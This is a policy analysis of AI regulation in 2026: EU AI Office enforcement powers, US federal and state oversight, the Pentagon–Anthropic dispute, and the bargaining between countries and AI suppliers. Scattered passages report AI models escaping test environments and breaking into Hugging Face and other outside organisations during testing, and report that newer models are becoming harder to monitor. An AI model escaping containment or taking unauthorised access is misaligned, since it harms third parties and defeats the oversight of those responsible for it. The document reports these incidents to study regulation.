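The AI Office sits inside the Commission, so it does not have to ask another authority to act on its findings. Its main powers over general-purpose models come from four articles of the Act:

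| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine the provider |

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

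*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while testers use it, and can seek every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may require the company to stop logging what the testers do, so that the company cannot learn which weaknesses they are looking for.

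The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these evaluations. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. Otherwise a company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

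On paper this is far stronger than the voluntary access that companies give Britain's AI Security Institute, but it has limits. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a model offered only to American organisations would probably fall outside it. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to hand over weights stored in California, but it cannot seize them there.

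### The staff who have to use the powers

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. Other counts of the safety team range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to the "over 40" that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave the Parliament. Most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

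The AI Office's safety team is less than half the size of the technical staff at Britain's institute, and it also supports investigations that companies with very large legal budgets may challenge in court. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical work on AI safety, which would be useful for designing tests but is a small fraction of the annual budget of Britain's institute.

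The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, an increase of about a quarter, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for a small regulator, though it would leave fewer people to notice a dangerous model from a company outside that group.

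### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on his experience representing providers. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

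More than 30 companies received requests about safety, security or copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training content. Companies that cooperated early therefore seem to have had an easier start.

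In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

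OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Virkkunen said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

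The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case may depend on an exemption in the Act, which generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the law does not apply to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would be stronger if a model on sale in the EU had the same dangerous abilities, because its provider must assess them. If the exemption does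 apply, the AI Office would have no power to punish a company for losing control of a model still in development, even though it could inspect almost everything about a finished model.

### What legal authority has been worth so far

The AI Act is a fairly strong counter-example to the claim that governments that court AI companies become unable to legislate. France had invested in Mistral and took up much of its argument, yet binding rules survived. The EU's structure probably helped, because winning over the French, German and Italian governments was not enough when the Parliament also had to agree. The omnibus is further evidence, since it left the powers over frontier models unchanged even as governments were making concessions to business elsewhere.

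Before August 2026, the AI Office could do little if a company sent it sparse documentation. It can now demand better documentation, and a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. Shortly before these powers took effect, Anthropic voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen told the Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary.

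Regulators can ask companies for documents much more easily than they can check them. An open letter from three organisations, supported by two members of Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. For example, an outsider cannot easily measure whether the computing used to train a model crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

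In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that companies largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena sees this as a problem that more access would not solve, and proposes a public classification of such choices so that the AI Office can compare them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This would let officials see more of how staff make those decisions, but it could also bring the officials closer to the people they regulate.

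Enforcement depends on political will as well as staff. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or even recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But recalling a popular American model would hurt European customers and anger the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party family as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement of the AI Act is weaker than he would like.

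Four months is short compared with EU investigations, which often take years. The new posts would make it easier for the AI Office to run its own evaluations, which would not depend on the companies' written answers.

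## The United States as home government and regulator

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Yet in 2026 its government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, declared the company a risk to military supply chains and demanded its executives' testimony in a consumer protection case. Officials relied mainly on powers that Congress had created for other purposes. Most frontier AI companies are American, so Washington's use of these powers also affects countries that depend on those companies' models.

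### Five relationships at once

The US government is first of all a customer of the frontier AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1, presumably because they expected the agencies to keep using them. The government also tests the companies' models, promotes the companies abroad through its export programme, regulates them and sometimes fights them in court.

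A company can be on good and bad terms with the government in the same week. On 25 September 2026, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined President Trump and other technology executives at the White House for the release of a voluntary safety accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House also launched an AI tool for government services that day, and the launch programme listed Google, Meta and SpaceX among its sponsors.

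### Federal testing from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, the Biden administration began enforcing a requirement that AI developers report their safety tests to the federal government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement when he returned to office in January 2025.

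Government testers have always needed the companies' consent to examine unreleased models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration also renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk.

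In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover assessments both before and after release, according to dig.watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* notes that companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards. Britain's institute has also tested models with reduced safeguards.

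The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it "tiny" and says some of its staff have left. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

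CAISSI cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but the centre would still depend on companies' cooperation unless Congress also gave it a right of access to their models.

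CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could tone down its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Both could happen, but without published results outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has toned down the findings.

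Some public work continues through partners. In October, Scale AI, a data company, published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in 2025, and a company partly owned by an AI developer is an awkward substitute for an independent government laboratory, even if the test is good.

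OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so the companies do not necessarily want federal testers to be weak. A respected tester benefits them commercially. It can reassure foreign customers, for example, and it strengthens the argument that individual states need not regulate frontier models themselves.

### An unpublished framework and a public accord

In July 2026, the Trump administration was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, following an executive order the president had signed in June (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). By early August, it had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems only weeks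 earlier.

The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also working out confidential safety measures with the companies, which were proposing ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which models the framework covers or what happens when one does badly.

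The accord of 29 September was at least public. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", and it was described as "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

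An audit of whether a system works as its designers intended is narrower than an audit of whether it is safe. The narrower audit should catch an agent that breaks into a website while doing research, but it could miss a model that gives excellent help with a dangerous experiment if the developer had judged that risk acceptable.

The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was weighing whether to give the accord legal force. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the same day's events. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents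 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

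Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days. SB 53's definition of these incidents covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that only breaks into a database would probably fall outside that part of the definition. The requirement may therefore not prevent delays like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach.

New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The revised version, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The technology industry had lobbied for changes, and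 the removal of the prohibition was probably its most valuable success in either state.

The companies disagreed more about these laws than their joint appearance at the White House suggests:

| Company | Federal pre-emption of state laws, 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed relief from state laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments as compliance, then welcomed the signed law |
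| Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws and called for a federal transparency standard | Endorsed the bill before it passed |
| Google | Asked Washington to pre-empt state laws on frontier models | Belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill |
| Meta | Favoured a single national approach | Funded a California political committee against strict AI rules, then called the signed law a positive step |

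OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed, while continuing to ask for a federal law. By then the act closely resembled a California law they already had to obey, so it added few new obligations for them.

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to do the same, but the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the freeze. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

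In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. SB 53 does not require outside audits, so the draft might have replaced a state rule with a stronger federal one. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

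By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they were nowhere near a consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The stalemate left the state laws in place, so it suited Anthropic better than Google or Meta, though Anthropic had wanted a federal law too.

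### What the companies and their executives spent on elections

Much of the election money has come through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes state-by-state regulation. Its founding donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

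Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates who favour lighter rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Google relied more on trade associations and launched no comparable committee in 2025.

Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, though a politician may not care much about the distinction. He and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. That is two and a half times what the government spends each year on CAISI. The donation helps explain why critics doubt that an administration will supervise its donors closely, but it doesn't prove that Brockman bought a policy, since Trump had opposed AI regulation before the donation.

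### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose, arguing that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to select and kill targets on their own, and that existing law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about ordinary people.

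In February 2026 officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to get safety reports, to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. They also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger.

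The government chose the designation, which relies on powers Congress had written mainly with foreign sabotage in mind, such as a hidden flaw in imported equipment. The designation excludes Anthropic from the military work it covers and can force other contractors to stop using Claude in that work. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, although the agreement allowed all lawful uses.

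The government had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

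That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because developers normally keep control of their models and update them. It might have been more convincing if the government had applied it to OpenAI as well. Still, the military reasonably worries that a company might change or withdraw a system during an operation because it disapproves of the mission.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

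### The bar on foreign users

The June order that blocked non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hurt Anthropic's customers as well as the company. It was also hard to enforce, because an online service can usually tell which country a user is in but not which passport they hold. To enforce a ban based on nationality, a service must either check citizenship or shut out many people the ban does not cover.

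American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A ban that follows the same principle can affect a frontier AI company's own researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals. Losing them could be worse for the company than losing some overseas sales.

The restriction was temporary, but it probably made the White House's September request about British testing harder to refuse.

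### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates AI. By 1 October, Ruiz's *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* had listed an FTC probe among the week's AI news. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

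A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. This standard could give the September accord some legal weight. A company that advertises independent audits but never has them done could face more legal trouble than one that promised nothing. That risk also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Consumer law fits some recent incidents poorly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company, not a ChatGPT subscriber. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can obtain an order that sets conditions on the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company violates the order. But its investigators can compel documents and testimony, which CAISSI's testers cannot.

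Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not said that either company broke the law.

### Anthropic's delay and the power to halt development

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. News reports differed on what had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas, who quotes Amodei's essay, says the delay affects the start of pretraining and leaves current models available.

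Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety work, and could extend the pause if it is unhappy with its progress by January. Protesters outside its offices had called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. The company had just gone public, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on news of the pause.

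No federal agency had asked for the delay, and none can stop Anthropic from ending it. Amodei wants that to change, and he asked for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs, independent audits, and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which is a fair reason to want a law and to expect little from voluntary waiting periods.

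Amodei also wants the US government to be able to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily, according to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). A bipartisan House bill, introduced in July after the OpenAI hacking incident, covers part of this: it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

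An emergency power to shut down a running model would help if an agent were attacking computers, provided the company could still switch it off. A power to halt the training of new models could prevent such an agent from existing, but officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone could test it. They would need far more expertise than $10 million a year is likely to buy.

### Who holds power

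The companies have had the most influence over rules written specifically for AI. Federal testing is voluntary, the September accord has no penalties, and New York removed the toughest part of its law. But despite their very large lobbying budgets, the companies lost heavily in the Senate's 99-to-1 vote, and they have not persuaded Congress to override California since.

The government is much stronger when it acts as a buyer, controls exports or enforces general consumer law. It could block access to Fable 5 and designate Anthropic a security risk without waiting for Congress to pass an AI bill. Presidents can use or drop such powers quickly, and they can use them against a company they dislike. The officials who hold these powers are mostly not the ones who test models, so a strong government response may not be based on evidence that a model is dangerous.

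The Pentagon dispute is the clearest example. After Anthropic asked for more limits on how the military could use its model, the government imposed one of its harshest measures against a frontier AI company. Anthropic refused to remove the limits, but it could not stop the Pentagon from turning to OpenAI. Washington's bargaining power came partly from the law and partly from having several American companies willing to supply it. The Pentagon would find it much harder to exclude a company that had the only model good enough for the military.

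## How the old and new bargains differ

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. A foreign ministry can change suppliers too, but if the new one is also American, Washington can still order it to stop serving the ministry. The countries that bargained with IBM, Intel and Apple had less reason to worry about this, because a computer or factory already in the country usually kept working whatever the US government did. They worried more about whether the company would share ownership, teach local firms or leave.

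### Five points of comparison

| | IBM in Japan, India and Brazil | Intel in Costa Rica | Apple in China | AI data centres | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company brings | Computers, maintenance and, in Japan, patents | Skilled jobs and exports | Orders, machinery and training | Computing power and some jobs | Use of the model and courses on using it |
| What it has sunk in the country | Little in India, a factory in Brazil | An assembly plant | Machinery and years of work with suppliers | Buildings, power supply and chips, often a partner's | Almost nothing |
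| How easily either side can leave | IBM left India in about six months, and India coped | Intel moved its assembly work twice | Apple has struggled to move | Hard for the owner, easier for a tenant | Easy for the company, harder for the host each year |
| What the home government can order | Tariffs on the host's exports | Played little part | Sanctions on Chinese companies | Limits on chip exports | An immediate end to foreigners' access |
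| Whether local firms learn to make the product | Yes in Japan, partly in Brazil, little in India | Few suppliers did, though engineers gained skills | Yes | They learn to run the centre | They mostly learn to use the model |

IBM left its machines, spare parts and test equipment behind in India, so a state company could keep the computers running. A ministry that loses access to an AI model keeps its own data and its staff's experience, but the model stays with the developer.

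The loss can also come much faster. Anthropic received the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for everyone late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). A company can restore an online service almost as quickly as it can shut it down, which is one advantage over a factory.

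In the older cases, the home government usually took the company's side. For example, the United States threatened Brazil's shoe exports to help American computer makers. The June order, by contrast, went against Anthropic's wishes. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this did not protect British users from the order.

Local firms also have less chance to learn how to make the product. Apple taught Chinese suppliers because it needed their parts. The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *Cut Off* that distillation explains part of the success of companies such as China's DeepSeek. But frontier developers lose business when competitors copy their models, so Leicht expects them to check customers' identities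 more strictly and limit what those customers can do.

### What a data centre leaves in the country

Data centres fit Vernon's theory fairly well. The World Bank's chapter *AI’s Political Impact* notes that companies routinely invest in heavily regulated countries but fear sudden changes in the rules. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that they have paid less attention to this risk than to construction or power supply.

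That risk to investors gives a government bargaining power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that a company with capital in the country is easier to regulate and inspect than one that serves it from another continent. The paper estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a government able to cut off its electricity could make a serious threat.

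Before construction, the best thing a government can offer is speed. In one model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $543 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. These figures are uncertain because companies keep much of the data private, but they suggest that a country with quick permits and grid connections can ask for more in return than one that offers only tax breaks.

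The company that owns a data centre may not own the AI model that runs there. In Sydney, OpenAI plans to be a customer at NEXTDC's campus. If Australia raised NEXTDC's taxes, OpenAI might only have to pay slightly more in rent.

Data centres also age faster than mines or refineries. Most of the money goes on computing equipment, and Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that chips wear out and need replacing with newer ones. The host may need an American export licence for the replacements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that even a model that runs on local machines will fall behind without updates from its developer. A government that seized an AI data centre might therefore end up with outdated computers.

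### How model access reverses the bargain

When a company supplies a country with access to an AI model, the obsolescing bargain is reversed, and bargaining power shifts toward the company over time. The company may have little in the country besides a sales office, while the host finds it harder to switch suppliers as it builds its services around the model.

Suppose a ministry pays 20 a year for a model and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. In the first year, switching would cost 2, for a new contract and some training. After three years of integration, the model handles the ministry's case files and thousands of officials rely on it, so switching would cost 40. The ministry compares the two suppliers over a four-year contract, ignoring interest.

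| | First year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | 2 | 40 |
| Switching cost per year of the new contract | 0.5 | 10 |
| Highest price before switching saves money | 20.5 | 30 |

The most the supplier can charge each year is the rival's annual price plus the switching cost spread over the years of the contract. It can raise its price by 2.5 per cent in the first year but by 50 per cent after three years. At 30 a year, it collects an extra 40 over the contract, which equals the ministry's switching cost. If the minister expects to be in office for only two more years and ignores what happens afterwards, the supplier can charge up to 40 a year.

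If using standard data formats and software that works with several models kept the switching cost to 12, the highest price after three years would be 23. These precautions could save the ministry up to 28 over the contract, so they might be worth paying for even if they made the original system somewhat slower to build. AI that writes software well may also make switching cheaper, though officials would still have to test and learn the new system.

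India reduced its dependence on IBM by creating a state maintenance company. A similar company could not reduce a country's dependence on Claude or ChatGPT without a copy of the model, and even with a copy, it would need a way to produce the next version.

The agreements in Singapore, Chile and Abu Dhabi are too recent to show whether suppliers will raise prices once governments depend on them. The arithmetic shows that suppliers could, but they might not, since overcharging one government would warn others that have not yet signed.

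### What rivals and open-weight models can do

A rival can also pay some of the cost of switching. If it offered the ministry free engineering help worth 24, the remaining cost would be 16, and the existing supplier could charge at most 24 a year. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their margins. If he is right, a supplier would find it hard to overcharge for routine work, because other companies' models would soon be good enough.

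Having several suppliers helps less when the problem is a shortage or a government order. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht separates the risk of high prices from the risks that a supplier will ration its computing power or cut a country off. Competition works well against high prices, and using data centres in several countries helps with rationing. Neither would help much if Washington cut off access to every American model.

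Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection against losing access. DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model in April 2026 under a licence that lets others use them freely, according to ORF Middle East. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a ministry already has.

Suppose the ministry could run an open-weight model for 12 a year, but would lose 11 a year because the model's answers were worse. Switching would add 10 a year, bringing the total to 33, only a little more than the 30 its current supplier could charge. An American cut-off would then be unpleasant but manageable. If the ministry instead had to defend computer networks against attackers using the newest models, worse answers might lose it 60 a year, and the fallback would cost the equivalent of 82.

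The value of an open-weight model therefore depends on how far behind the frontier it is and how much that gap matters. Leicht has put the lag at four months in one discussion and six to nine months in another, and he is not sure that Chinese developers will keep releasing their best work. The World Bank recommends open-weight models as one way to reduce dependence, though running one for a whole government takes a lot of computing power.

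### Oil concessions and sovereignty as a product

Governments worry about dependence, and some companies now sell a remedy for it. The chipmaker Nvidia tells governments that every country needs "sovereign AI", while Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer European customers "sovereign" cloud services. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare this marketing with the conduct of British and American oil companies in the Middle East before nationalisation. They worry that the sellers will define what sovereignty means.

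Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists and presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company responded to disputes over profits and labour with royalty formulas. This kept negotiations focused on how much Iran should receive rather than who should control the oil.

Yew and colleagues see something similar in cloud companies' offers of encryption and local data storage. These measures can keep some intruders out, but the supplier can still end the service, as Microsoft did for an Israeli military unit in 2025.

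The comparison is most useful for worker training. New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but those countries often lacked the access and expertise to check what the companies were doing. Local workers had learned to operate particular machines, while most engineering and research stayed abroad.

Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues suggest asking whether such courses teach skills that transfer to other suppliers' products. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models, for example, is open source, but a licence to use it in a working service starts at $4,500 a year per chip. A country using it on 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year at that price.

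Yew and colleagues admit the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host already had, and they had to go where the oil was. AI companies say they are bringing the resource with them, and they can build in many countries. Yew and colleagues reply that this claim can hide what the companies take out, including data and local electricity.

That reply is fair, but the difference matters a great deal for bargaining. Saudi Arabia kept its oil when it nationalised Aramco, whereas a government that nationalised a data centre would have no claim on the next model. The study also relies heavily on companies' publicity, so it is better evidence of how they market sovereignty than of what their contracts provide.

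### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

A country would be in a much stronger position if a frontier company moved its headquarters and research there. Some Europeans suggested that Anthropic do this in early 2026, when the Pentagon said it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. They thought Anthropic might prefer governments that shared its concern for safety.

Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that the idea of Anthropic moving to Europe was unrealistic. Anthropic was about to gain access to around a million Amazon chips in the United States, while Europe's entire public network of AI computers had about 57,000. Anthropic also needed American investors and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It has since done so, so a move could no longer delay the sale, but its new shareholders would probably object to a move that cut it off from most of its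 computers.

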